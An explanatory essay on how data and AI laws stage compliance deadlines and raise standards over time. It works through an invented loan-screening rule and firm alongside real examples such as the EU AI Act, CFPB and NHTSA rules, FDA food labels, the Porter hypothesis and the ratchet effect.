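# Phased deadlines and rising standards in data and AI regulation

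## What are phased deadlines and rising standards?

Phased deadlines and rising standards are two ways of spreading a legal requirement over time. With a phased deadline, a legislature or regulator adopts a rule now and requires firms to comply later, often in several stages. With a rising standard, the requirement becomes stricter in steps after firms have begun to meet it. Governments have long used both for cars and household appliances, and laws on personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) now have long timetables too.

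A phased deadline sets who has to comply and from when, without changing the requirement itself. A rising standard changes what a firm must do to comply. A single law can combine the two. The terms that lawyers and regulators use are easiest to learn by following one rule from its adoption to its full effect, so the example below uses a made-up rule and firm.

### An invented rule for loan screening

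Suppose many banks use AI tools to sort loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse, and a parliament wants the tools to make fewer mistakes. On 1 March 2027 it adopts a law under which the regulator tests each tool on a file of old applications that experienced loan officers have already judged by hand. From 1 March 2029, a tool may disagree with the officers in no more than 8 cases out of 100. The limit falls to 6 in 100 on 1 March 2031 and to 4 in 100 on 1 March 2033, when the law reaches its full effect. Tarn, a small software company, sells a screening tool to forty banks, and in 2027 the tool disagrees with the officers in 11 cases out of 100.

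The government publishes the law on the day it is adopted, and the law enters into force twenty days later, on 21 March 2027. **Entry into force** is the date on which a law becomes part of the legal order. Tarn can keep selling the tool unchanged after that date, because the limit binds only from the **application date**, 1 March 2029. The period between adoption and application, here two years, is the **lead time**, or transition period. Tarn can use this time to collect better data, retrain the tool and persuade forty banks to install the new version.

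EU law routinely separates the two dates. For example, a 2012 regulation on air operations entered into force on the third day after its publication but applied only from 28 October of that year. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses this example in its guidance note *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*. According to the note, nobody can enforce the new duties or claim the new privileges before the application date. Authorities may prepare, and may even issue certificates early, as long as each certificate states the later date from which it is valid. So under the loan law, an applicant whom Tarn's tool wrongly refuses in 2028 cannot enforce the 8 percent limit in court, and a rival whose tool already passes the test cannot rely on its new certificate before March 2029.

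American agencies call much the same two dates the effective date and the compliance date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, has a real rule similar to the invented one, covering the data that lenders must report about small-business loan applications. It took effect on 30 June 2026, and all covered lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

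Suppose Tarn is late, and its tool still gets 11 cases in 100 wrong on 1 March 2029. Tarn has to withdraw the tool or risk a fine, unless the law offers some relief.

One form of relief is an **enforcement pause**, or grace period, in which the duty already applies but the authority does not investigate or fine. With a one-year pause, Tarn would be breaking the law from March 2029 but would face no fine before March 2030. A later application date would protect Tarn better, because it would have no duty to break until then. During a pause, for example, a bank whose contract with Tarn promises a lawful tool might refuse to pay. South Korea is running such a pause. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry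 can still act in exceptional cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life.

**Grandfathering** also helps Tarn by exempting products already on the market from the new rule, either permanently or until their makers change them. If the loan law exempted existing tools until their next revision, Tarn could lawfully sell the version with an 11 percent error rate in 2029, 2031 and 2035. It would also have a good reason not to improve that version, because an update that cut the error rate to 9 percent would end the exemption and Tarn could not sell the updated tool.

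*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes the same effect in older industries. It surveys American rules whose strictness depends on when a product or plant entered service. Grandfathering is partly practical, because building a pollution control into a new plant usually costs less than fitting it to an old one. Many people also think it unfair to change the rules midway, and existing firms can lobby for rules that benefit them by making entry more expensive for newcomers. But when standards raise the price of new cars, some owners keep their old ones longer, and since old cars pollute more, total pollution can rise for a while. The studies that Stavins reviews confirm that owners delay replacement, but they find an actual increase in pollution only in some cases.

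### Five ways to stage a rule

The loan law as described has one application date for everyone. Real laws often have several, and legislators divide them up in different ways.

Staging **by duty** means that some obligations in a law apply before others. For example, Tarn might have to publish its error rate from 2028 and meet the limit from 2029. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, is staged this way. The Act generally applies from 11 December 2027, but under Article 71, reproduced in Prighter's *Transitional and Final Provisions*, the chapter on the bodies that will assess products applies from 11 June 2026 and manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. This order is practical, since firms cannot have their products assessed until those bodies are in place.

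Legislators can also stage a rule **by risk**, usually starting with the most dangerous products. A loan law might cover mortgage tools in 2029 and store-card tools in 2030 because a wrongly refused mortgage does more harm. European medical device law follows this order in phasing out devices still sold under the earlier rules. *Important notification* (2023), from the Romanian medicines agency ANMDMR, gives the last date as 31 December 2027 for the highest-risk class and most implants in the class below, and 31 December 2028 for lower-risk devices. The EU AI Act is staged by both duty and risk. Under the original timetable, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, bans on certain uses applied from February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were postponed and now apply from December 2027 at the earliest (Software Improvement Group, 2026).

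Staging **by firm size** usually gives small firms more time to comply. The CFPB's rule on personal financial data, which requires banks to share a customer's data at the customer's request, has five compliance dates a year apart. The first, 1 April 2026, is for banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and the last, 1 April 2030, is for those with between $850 million and $1.5 billion, according to CFPB's *§ 1033.121 Compliance dates*. A federal court stayed the dates on 29 October 2025, after the agency had announced plans to extend them, according to CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. Staging by size can also be hard to apply when one firm supplies another. Tarn is small, but if the loan law went by the bank's size rather than the software company's, Tarn would have to be ready by its largest customer's deadline.

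A rule can treat **new and existing products** differently. It can exempt existing products permanently, which is the extreme form of grandfathering, or give them a later date or a looser limit. For example, new loan tools might have to meet the 8 percent limit in 2029 and tools already in use in 2032, so Tarn's old version could stay in use for three more years.

The remaining method, staging **by share of sales**, suits firms that sell many models and replace them in rotation. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses it for event data recorders, the devices that store a car's speed and braking just before a crash. A December 2024 rule lengthened the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten, for all new cars with recorders from September 2027. After carmakers petitioned against the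 date, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced it with a phase-in. At least 25 percent of the recorder-equipped vehicles that a manufacturer builds in the year from September 2028 must comply, rising to 50 percent and then 75 percent in the next two years, and to all of them from September 2031. Each manufacturer must report its numbers every year. The rule is also staged by size, as firms that make fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year are exempt from the phase-in and must comply from September 2032.

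The technical requirement stays at 20 seconds and ten readings throughout those years. Only the number of cars that must meet it grows, so the recorder rule is a phased deadline, not a rising standard. For Tarn, with its forty banks, a 25 percent first step would mean supplying ten with a tool that meets the limit and leaving thirty with the old one for now.

### What a rule can require

A timetable sets when a firm must comply. The requirements can take several forms, which affect how much time the firm needs.

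A **performance standard** sets the result a firm must reach and lets the firm choose the method. The 8 percent limit is a performance standard because Tarn may meet it with better data, a different model or a human check on doubtful cases. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, gives the example of a cap on the grams of carbon dioxide a power plant emits per kilowatt-hour.

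A **technology standard** prescribes the method or equipment a firm must use. A loan law of this type would require Tarn to use a certain kind of model, or to have a loan officer review every refusal, whatever the effect on the error rate. Compliance can be easy to check, but the regulator has to know a good deal about the firm's options to choose well.

A **technology-forcing rule** requires performance that existing technology cannot deliver, but sets the deadline far enough ahead for someone to develop technology that can. If the best loan tool on the market got 5 cases in 100 wrong, a limit of 2 in 100 from 2033 would be technology-forcing. The best-known case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which called for 90 percent cuts in the main pollutants from car exhausts by the mid-1970s.

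How far a technology-forcing rule may reach beyond present technology depends partly on the definition. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), from an American scientific advisory body, reserves the term for limits that engineers have shown to be feasible in an experiment or pilot but that no technology in wide commercial use can meet. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, similarly describes standards that are out of reach today but for which present information shows a way to comply later. Under either definition, the regulator is relying on a prototype to succeed, not just choosing a number it would like to see. Technology-forcing is also compatible with both of the other forms. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that a regulator can force technology by setting a result that nobody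 can yet achieve or by naming an unfinished technology that firms must perfect.

### The proposal and the fears behind it

The proposal combines a phased deadline with a rising standard. It would give firms two or three years to adapt their products to a new requirement, then raise the requirement at known intervals. The loan law works this way, with two years of lead time and a stricter limit every two years after that.

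"Known intervals" can describe several arrangements. Under a fixed schedule, such as 8, 6 and 4 in 100, Tarn knows both the dates and the limits in 2027. A formula might instead tie each new limit to what the tools on the market have achieved, so Tarn knows how the limit will be calculated but not what it will be. With periodic review, the law fixes only the dates when the regulator will reconsider the limit, and Tarn has to guess what the limit will be after each review.

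One fear behind the proposal is that a sudden rule will stall useful products. NHTSA faced this risk with its rule on crash recorders. The rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, so a manufacturer that could not redesign in time could lawfully switch the recorder off. The carmakers' trade association warned that this could happen under the 2027 deadline, and NHTSA cited the risk when it postponed the date. It is hard to judge from outside how serious the risk was. NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which opposed the delay, said the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. Parts suppliers replied that it could mean larger capacitors, new circuit board layouts and perhaps new crash tests.

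The other fear is that a fixed rule will become outdated. Once a firm meets a fixed standard, that standard gives it no reason to improve further, a weakness that the IPCC noted in environmental regulation. An added worry with AI is that products change faster than the law. *AI regulations are already out of date* (2026) reports that legal experts on two panels at a trade show of the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2026 said most AI regulations of the last few years were already irrelevant. That is their opinion, and "irrelevant" is a strong word for laws that firms still have to obey. In the loan example, if ordinary tools in 2033 get only 2 cases in 100 wrong, a limit still set at 8 no longer constrains anyone.

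## Why give firms two or three years to comply?

Under the loan law, Tarn has two years before the 8 percent limit applies. The delay harms applicants, because during that time Tarn's tool keeps refusing people whom a loan officer would have accepted. The main argument for the delay is that a firm spends more on the same change when it has to hurry, and may drop a useful product if hurrying costs too much.

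### Why haste costs more

Firms redesign most products periodically, and a required change costs them less when it coincides with a redesign they had already planned. In 2016, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised the nutrition label on packaged food, a change that affected over 30,000 manufacturers and close to 800,000 products. The FDA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Final Rules* estimates that this would cost $4.8 billion over twenty years if every manufacturer had two years to comply, $4.1 billion with three years and $3.5 billion with four.

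Most of the saving comes from labels, because with more time fewer firms have to print new ones outside their normal schedule. The rest comes from recipes, which the FDA expected some firms to change, for example to keep a health claim. A short deadline means overtime, extra staff and rush charges from suppliers. The FDA estimated recipe costs at $1.45 billion under the timetable it adopted, which gave large firms two years and small ones three, and at $1.28 billion if all firms had three or four years.

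Some delays are outside the firm's control. Tarn can pay its programmers overtime, but it cannot make forty banks test and install a new version faster than their own procedures allow. If its contracts fix the price of the tool until 2030, it must also absorb the cost of the upgrade or renegotiate with banks that know it has a deadline.

Auditors can be even scarcer. The EU AI Act requires an outside assessment for some high-risk systems, and only bodies that the authorities have designated for that type of system may carry it out, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Suppose the loan law had a similar requirement, 400 firms each needed a tool tested, and ten approved assessors could each test two tools a month. The last firm would get its certificate after twenty months, however much it was willing to pay. A twelve-month deadline would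 leave 160 firms without certificates, including some whose tools met the standard.

In management theory, *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) calls this general pattern "time compression diseconomies." It illustrates the pattern with a joke about an American who asks a British lord how to get such a gorgeous lawn. The lord recommends good soil, good seed, and daily watering for five centuries. The underlying idea is diminishing returns, meaning that when time is fixed, each extra unit of money or effort adds less. A firm that spends a given sum on research each year for two years learns more than one that spends twice as much for a single year. A later formal model, in *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, derives the higher cost of speed from the same assumption.

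Dierickx and Cool, who were explaining why rivals cannot quickly copy a leading firm, note that many processes do not cost more when done faster. The same is true of many regulatory duties. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot probably costs a bank about the same whether it has three months or three years to comply. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks were glad of the extra time for high-risk systems but still had to disclose their chatbots from August 2026. That split seems sensible, since only the high-risk duties need much building and testing.

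### How a short deadline can stall a useful product

The simplest way is for a firm to withdraw its product. Suppose Tarn expects to earn another 600,000 euros from its tool before replacing it, and that the upgrade costs 400,000 euros at a normal pace and 800,000 in a rush. Tarn would upgrade the tool if the deadline were long but withdraw it if the deadline were short, and the banks would then lose a product that would have met the limit a year or so later. Many apps left the market when the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, began to apply.

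A firm may also hold back a launch until it has its certificate, or take engineers off a new product to fix an old one. These losses are hard to see because people don't miss a product they have never used. They are also hard to verify, so a trade association can predict them with little risk of being proved wrong.

Small firms are the most likely to give up altogether. Legal review and documentation cost roughly the same for a firm of any size, so a bill of 200,000 euros is 2 percent of revenue for a firm that earns 10 million a year and 20 percent for one that earns 1 million. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, argues that such fixed costs keep small firms out of the market. More time does not remove these costs, but it can reduce the part that comes from rushing. The FDA gave food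 firms with sales under $10 million a third year to update their labels, and estimated that this cut their average cost from $8,062 to $6,864. Those firms made up about 95 percent of manufacturers but sold only 48 percent of the products, so the extra year helped nearly every firm while about half the products still had to meet the earlier deadline.

The public loses out when a withdrawn product could have complied with more time, or when people cannot do without it in the meantime, as with some medical devices. But if a tool gets 11 cases in 100 wrong and its maker could never bring that down to the required 8, its withdrawal is what the law was meant to achieve.

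### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the two costs pull against each other. All the numbers are invented. Call the lead time T, in months. Suppose haste costs the makers of loan tools K/T in total, so that halving the time doubles the cost, and suppose wrong refusals cost applicants h for every month they continue. The total cost is then

K/T + hT

Extending a lead time of T months by one month reduces the cost of rushed compliance by about K/T² and adds h in harm. The best lead time is where these two amounts are equal, which gives T = √(K/h).

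If K is 144 million euro-months (dividing this by months gives euros) and h is 0.25 million euros a month, the best lead time is √576, or 24 months. The table also shows the case where the harm is four times as high. All costs are in millions of euros.

| Lead time | Cost of haste | Harm at 0.25 a month | Total | Harm at 1 a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 6 | 30 |
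| 12 months | 12 | 3 | 15 | 12 | **24** |
| 24 months | 6 | 6 | **12** | 24 | 30 |
| 36 months | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 | 40 |
| 48 months | 3 | 12 | 15 | 48 | 51 |

With the lower harm, choosing 36 months instead of 24 adds only 1 million euros to the total cost, while choosing 6 months more than doubles it. A wrong guess about the harm also has a limited effect on the best lead time, which depends on the square root of the harm. Four times the harm halves the best lead time, from 24 months to 12.

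The FDA's estimates of the food label's net benefits also change little with the deadline. Benefits to consumers fall from $33.2 billion with two years to $32.4 billion with three and $32.0 billion with four, but costs fall too, leaving net benefits of $28.4 billion, $28.3 billion and $28.5 billion. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had urged the agency to choose a longer period because it would cut compliance costs considerably and raise net benefits. It was right about compliance costs, but waiting four years instead of two raises net benefits by only $0.1 billion, which means little when the FDA's range for the benefits of the rule it adopted runs from $2.8 billion to $77.7 billion.

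The FDA's figures also suggest that K/T only roughly describes the cost of haste. Under the formula, moving from two years to three saves twice as much as moving from three to four. The FDA expected nearly equal savings from the two steps, $0.7 billion and $0.6 billion, presumably because label redesigns are spread over many years.

### Earlier dates for the worst practices

If a practice does sixteen times as much harm as in the first case, the best lead time falls from 24 months to 6. A short deadline is also often less burdensome for such practices, because a firm can usually stop doing something faster than it can rebuild a product. Both are reasons to put bans first. The AI Act did so, giving firms six months before its first bans applied and, originally, two years or more for high-risk systems.

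The 2026 amendment kept the same order. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but it also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called nudification apps. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, a little over four months after the amendment entered into force. Some firms needed that time because the bans also cover general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

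People who want duties to apply at once may object to a delay of even a few months. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected when EU governments were considering a February 2027 start for the nudification ban. That date would leave "almost one year of harm", Caroli said in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). The calculation supports this view for an app whose main purpose is to undress people in images. Its maker has nothing to redesign, so K and the best lead time are both close to zero.

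### What the calculation leaves out

The sum of the two costs doesn't show who pays them. At 24 months, firms and applicants each lose 6 million euros. At 36 months, firms lose 4 million and applicants lose 9 million. The FDA made a real choice of this kind when it delayed its label deadlines by about a year and a half. The FDA's *Food Labeling* (2018) estimates that the extension saved manufacturers $1.0 billion and cost consumers, who waited longer for better labels, $0.9 billion. That is a net gain of $0.1 billion, but none of the manufacturers' savings went to consumers.

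That gain may actually be a loss. The FDA admitted shortcomings in its estimate of how well the new labels worked, and said that its requests for better data had produced none. One commenter worried that consumers might be losing more than manufacturers saved. The agency replied that any analysis made in advance can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but it does little to address the concern when the estimated gain is so small.

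A deeper problem is that the formula treats irreversible harm like any other harm, to be weighed month by month against the disadvantages of haste. This is tolerable for an applicant who gets a loan from another bank three weeks later, but much less so for someone whose faked intimate picture is circulating at school. The EU amendment cites the risk of serious and lasting psychological harm from such images. Where nobody can undo or compensate the harm, it makes more sense to ask how fast firms can comply than which lead time best balances harm against the disadvantages of haste.

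Firms also know K better than the regulator does, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the makers of loan tools persuade the regulator that K is 576 million euro-months, four times the true figure. The regulator then calculates a lead time of 48 months instead of 24. The firms' true cost of haste falls from 6 million euros to 3 million, while the harm to applicants rises from 6 million to 12 million. Regulators can check such claims against suppliers' prices or against firms that already comply, but neither check helps much when a product is new to everyone.

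Finally, the formula assumes that firms use the time they get. Many start only when the deadline is near, and some bet that it will be postponed. If every firm starts twelve months before the application date, haste costs 12 million euros whatever the lead time. The total cost is then 15 million for a 12-month deadline, 18 million for a 24-month deadline and 21 million for a 36-month deadline, with the increase due entirely to extra harm.

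A late start can be reasonable if firms don't yet know what they have to build. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. A firm waiting for such a standard has useful lead time only once the standard comes out.

The FDA made the opposite assumption, that many manufacturers would comply early. It valued the new labels at an average of $2.2 billion a year, yet estimated that moving the deadline from two years to four would cost consumers only $1.2 billion, largely because many products would carry the new label well before the deadline. How much a long lead time costs the public therefore depends a good deal on when firms start to comply, which a regulator has to guess in advance.

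### Products already on the market

The calculation also assumes that the harm stops on the application date, but grandfathering lets some of it continue. Suppose half of the harmful loan tools are exempt and stay in use for five more years. If all the tools together cause 0.25 million euros of harm a month, the exempt half would cause another 7.5 million, more than the 6 million from the whole two-year lead time.

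An exemption can also lengthen the life of the products it covers, as with old cars. In the basic model Stavins sets out, a firm runs a machine until the rising cost of upkeep matches what the machine earns, and more expensive replacements delay that point.

Stavins reports estimates of the effect for American cars after stricter limits applied to new models in 1981. Sales of new cars were 2 to 5 percent lower over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2 percent, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. The increases were temporary because older cars wore out. After six years emissions of all three were down, and by 1990 hydrocarbons were 15 percent lower than they would have been without the rule.

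Power plants last much longer. One study in the same survey found that environmental regulation raised their age by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no clear effect of age on emissions. Another found that electricity companies ran their old, exempt plants harder and cut the output of new ones, whose scrubbers (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide) were expensive to run. The American rules also ended a plant's exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions, which discouraged even useful upgrades.

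Stavins expects the damage to be worst where products last long, where new ones are much cleaner than old ones, and where old ones get dirtier with age. AI only partly fits this description. New systems improve quickly, and a loan tool trained on data about 2026 borrowers may make more mistakes as borrowers change. But software does not usually stay in use for forty years, and a firm that cannot make major changes to its product will soon lose customers to firms that can.

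The AI Act's broad exemption covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their makers significantly change the design. The 2026 amendment makes explicit that one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list, so if Tarn sold its tool to one bank in November 2027, it could sell the same version to the other thirty-nine in 2029 without any certificate. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the Act sets no date for clearing other old systems off the market, although product safety laws generally do set one for old products.

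The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives as reasons legal certainty, time to adapt, and continued use of systems without interruption. Without an exemption, a hospital or bank that bought a lawful system would have to replace it or switch it off. Exemptions also make laws easier to pass. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that exempting old polluting equipment lowers the visible cost of a rule and so weakens opposition to it. But it sees no public health reason for the exemption, since pollution does the same damage whether its source is old or new.

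Critics fear that the exemption and the postponement make each other worse, because a later deadline gives firms more time to get products onto the market before it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that makers of the riskiest systems gain most from releasing them before the deadline, because those systems would face the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects some firms to rush out systems for this reason. These were predictions made in April 2026, but the incentive is clear. A final compliance date for old products would weaken it. So would an easier standard for firms that comply early, which Stavins says one American rule on nitrogen oxides offered.

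### The case for no new rule

The formula gives the best date for a rule that somebody has already decided to adopt. It leaves out costs that don't depend on the date, so it can't show whether the rule is worth adopting. Keeping records for the new food label, for instance, costs about $21 million under every timetable the FDA considered. If these costs exceed the rule's total benefits, the rule isn't worth adopting, whatever the lead time.

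The International Center for Law & Economics thinks that many AI-specific rules would fail this test. It wants regulators to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence. Its main reason is what economists call option value. A regulator that waits can still write a better rule, but firms cannot recover money they have spent on complying with a bad one. Irreversibility is therefore also an argument for waiting. A long lead time only partly answers this objection, because delay alone does not correct a badly aimed rule.

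The centre's model is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred federal regulators from setting safety rules for private human spaceflight, unless there was a serious accident, and it has since extended the ban several times. The centre credits the policy with helping a large industry to grow, but that industry includes uncrewed lunar landers, and it is hard to know how much of the growth had to do with passengers. More importantly, space tourists received a written account of the risks and agreed to them, and regulators kept their powers to protect everyone else. People who apply for a loan usually haven't agreed to any such risks, and may not know that software made the decision.

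A lead time gives legislators some of the flexibility the centre wants, since they can amend a law before it applies if they learn it is wrong. But firms know this too, and each postponement gives them more reason to delay compliance and wait for another.

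## Why keep raising a standard, and how is each step set?

Once Tarn's tool meets the 8 percent limit, any pressure to improve it further has to come from the banks. They have some reason to press, since a bank loses its profit on the loan when the tool rejects a good customer. But the applicant may lose much more, such as a house or a business, so banks will pay for less accuracy than applicants would want. Lowering the limit again can close part of that gap.

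Regulators also learn more about what a rule costs after they adopt it. When Congress passed limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, analysts expected the first phase to cost $300 to $600 or more per ton. Emission permits later traded at about $170 to $250 a ton, as Porter and van der Linde report in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). If Congress had known the lower figure, it could have required deeper cuts. Forecasts can also underestimate costs, so new cost information is a reason to review a standard, but only sometimes a reason to raise it.

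The remaining argument for raising a standard in steps is that it can reduce political opposition. If parliament proposed a limit of 4 in 100 for 2029, almost every maker of loan tools would have a reason to fight the law. If it proposed 8 in 100 instead, makers already close to that limit might stay neutral, or even support it because it would cause trouble for their weaker rivals. Once the law is in place, the stricter limits take effect automatically unless opponents win a new vote to stop them.

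A modest first step has a drawback, though. Porter and van der Linde argue that firms meet a lax rule with a cheap add-on and rethink their products only when a rule is strict. Suppose Tarn can reach 8 in 100 with a patch costing 200,000 euros and 6 in 100 with a second patch costing 300,000, but needs a new model costing 600,000 to reach 4 in 100. If it learns of each step only as it comes, it may pay for all three, a total of 1.1 million euros. If the law sets out every step in 2027, and two years is enough to build the new model, Tarn can start on it right away and save 500,000 euros by skipping the patches.

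### Can stricter rules pay for themselves?

Porter and van der Linde claimed that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance, or more than offset it. Economists call this the **Porter hypothesis**. If it held generally, raising a standard would cost firms little, and most of the argument about how fast to raise it would disappear.

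Porter and van der Linde argue that firms may need a regulator to push them into profitable changes, because managers have limited attention and miss good opportunities. Their evidence includes Green Lights, a voluntary EPA programme that advised companies on lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before they joined.

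Their other examples are individual firms. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker, faced closure for violating its wastewater permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused the water, less than half the price of a conventional treatment plant, and saved over $115,000 a year. At a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey, changes made to meet new standards raised yield by 40 percent and saved $740,000 a year, although the company later closed the plant. These cases show that offsets exist but not how common they are, and Porter and van der Linde acknowledge that nobody had yet made a broad count.

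Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such cases are exceptions and that the offsets are tiny compared with the costs. Their figures for the United States in 1992, reported in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, put spending on pollution control at $102 billion and offsets at less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde could answer that American rules of the time were badly designed, because many prescribed a particular technology and left firms little room to innovate. That answer is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders can blame any disappointing result on the design of the rule.

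Later researchers split the claim into a weak version, that regulation leads firms to innovate, and a strong version, that it leaves them better off. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) summarises a study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both. The study found that regulation raised spending on research but still hurt business performance overall. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pooled 58 papers and found that regulation had a positive effect on green innovation, which supports the weak version.

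The strong version has less support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and most often found no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for countries or regions than for firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, but that seems generous because most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The findings count against the fear that strict rules generally ruin an industry. Still, a regulator who wants to raise a standard should assume that firms will bear a net cost and ask whether the public benefit exceeds it.

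### The ratchet effect

A regulator needs to know what firms can achieve to set the next step well, and the firms know this best. But a firm may conceal a good result if it expects the regulator to make that result next year's minimum. Economists first noticed this **ratchet effect** in Soviet planning. As Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for the following years, which gave its manager a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this choice as a trade-off between a higher reward today and harder targets later.

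Suppose Tarn develops a version of its tool that gets only 3 cases in 100 wrong. If it shows this result, it wins new customers worth 500,000 euros this year. But the regulator then holds Tarn to that error rate, and the extra testing and staff cost it 300,000 euros in each of the next three years, or 900,000 euros in total. Tarn is therefore 400,000 euros better off if it hides the new version and keeps selling the old one, and applicants never benefit from the improvement.

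The outcome depends on how the regulator sets the next limit.

| Basis for the next limit | Gain now | Later cost of showing the result | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's own result | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| A schedule fixed in advance | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| The industry's best result, when a rival's is better | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| The industry's best result, when Tarn's is best and no rival would match it | 5 | 9 | −4 |

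Under a fixed schedule, Tarn faces the same later limits whatever it shows in 2029, so it has no reason to hide its results. The disadvantage is that the limits don't tighten if makers improve faster than expected. If every maker can reach 3 in 100 by 2030, the limit in 2033 will still be 4 in 100.

With a best-performer target, most firms can safely show good results because another firm's result sets the limit. The leader still has a reason to hide its result, but hiding works only if no rival reveals an equally good tool. If the chance that a rival reveals one is p, hiding saves Tarn an expected 9 × (1 − p). Tarn will show its result when this is less than 5, which happens when p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. So the method works well in an industry with several strong competitors, but badly where one firm is far ahead or where firms agree to hold back.

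Some experimental evidence supports the role of competition. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) studied workers who could expect firms to respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay. They found a substantial ratchet effect when the labour market had no competition, and almost none once they introduced competition. The comparison with regulation is loose, because Tarn can't look for another regulator the way a worker can look for another employer.

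The regulator can also help by promising that a new result will not affect the limit until the third year. With that promise, showing the result costs Tarn 3 and brings in 5. Porter and van der Linde recommend a similar promise for a different reason. They want regulators to commit to a standard for about five years so that firms invest in real innovation instead of settling for small fixes.

### A proposal to rank firms and raise the floor

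Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000), in *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, proposed basing a whole system of regulation on comparisons between firms. Their subject was child labour, long hours and dangerous conditions in factories that supply global brands. They thought that fixed international rules could not fit both a plant with 5,000 workers and a village workshop with a dozen. Voluntary codes of conduct were too loose, because a company could make vague promises and hire a lenient auditor to confirm that it had kept them.

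Under their system, each firm reports its wages, hours and working conditions to a certified monitor. The monitor checks the report, ranks the firm against similar ones on its present performance and how fast it is improving, and publishes the ranking and the method used. Consumers, campaigners and governments can then put pressure on low-ranked firms. Once a good practice is common, it becomes the minimum for everyone, and the process starts again from there. Monitors compete too, since a firm with good conditions will want a monitor whose approval people trust.

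Nobody can call such a standard impossible, because a competitor already meets it. A firm also gains something by showing a good result, which reduces the ratchet effect. However, ranking firms on their rate of improvement tempts them to spread out the gains they report. A firm that could go from 11 errors to 5 in a single year would appear to improve for longer if it reported 8 in the first year and 5 in the second.

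In 2000 the evidence was promising but mostly fragmentary. Nike, for example, rated its subcontractors and gave double weight to labour and environmental scores. High scorers often won more lucrative orders, and Nike cancelled some contracts over poor scores. But Sabel and colleagues found little research on whether factory conditions had improved, and they noted that poorly trained consultants had carried out some of Nike's early audits.

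The law professor Ian Ayres liked the idea of competition but objected to raising the standard endlessly. Ayres argued in *Monetize Labor Practices* that manufacturers will cooperate less if they sense that nothing they do will ever be enough. The proposal Ayres was criticising offers no safe harbour, meaning a level of performance that a firm can be sure is enough. Ayres would rather have firms publish the average hourly labour cost behind each product and let buyers decide what is fair. A single number is easier to check than a monitor's overall judgment, but it gives buyers little information about fire exits or fumes, as Ayres partly concedes. A timetable with known steps also provides a safe harbour, at least for a while. Under the loan law, for example, a tool with 7 errors in 100 is safe until March 2031.

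### A fixed schedule: website certificates

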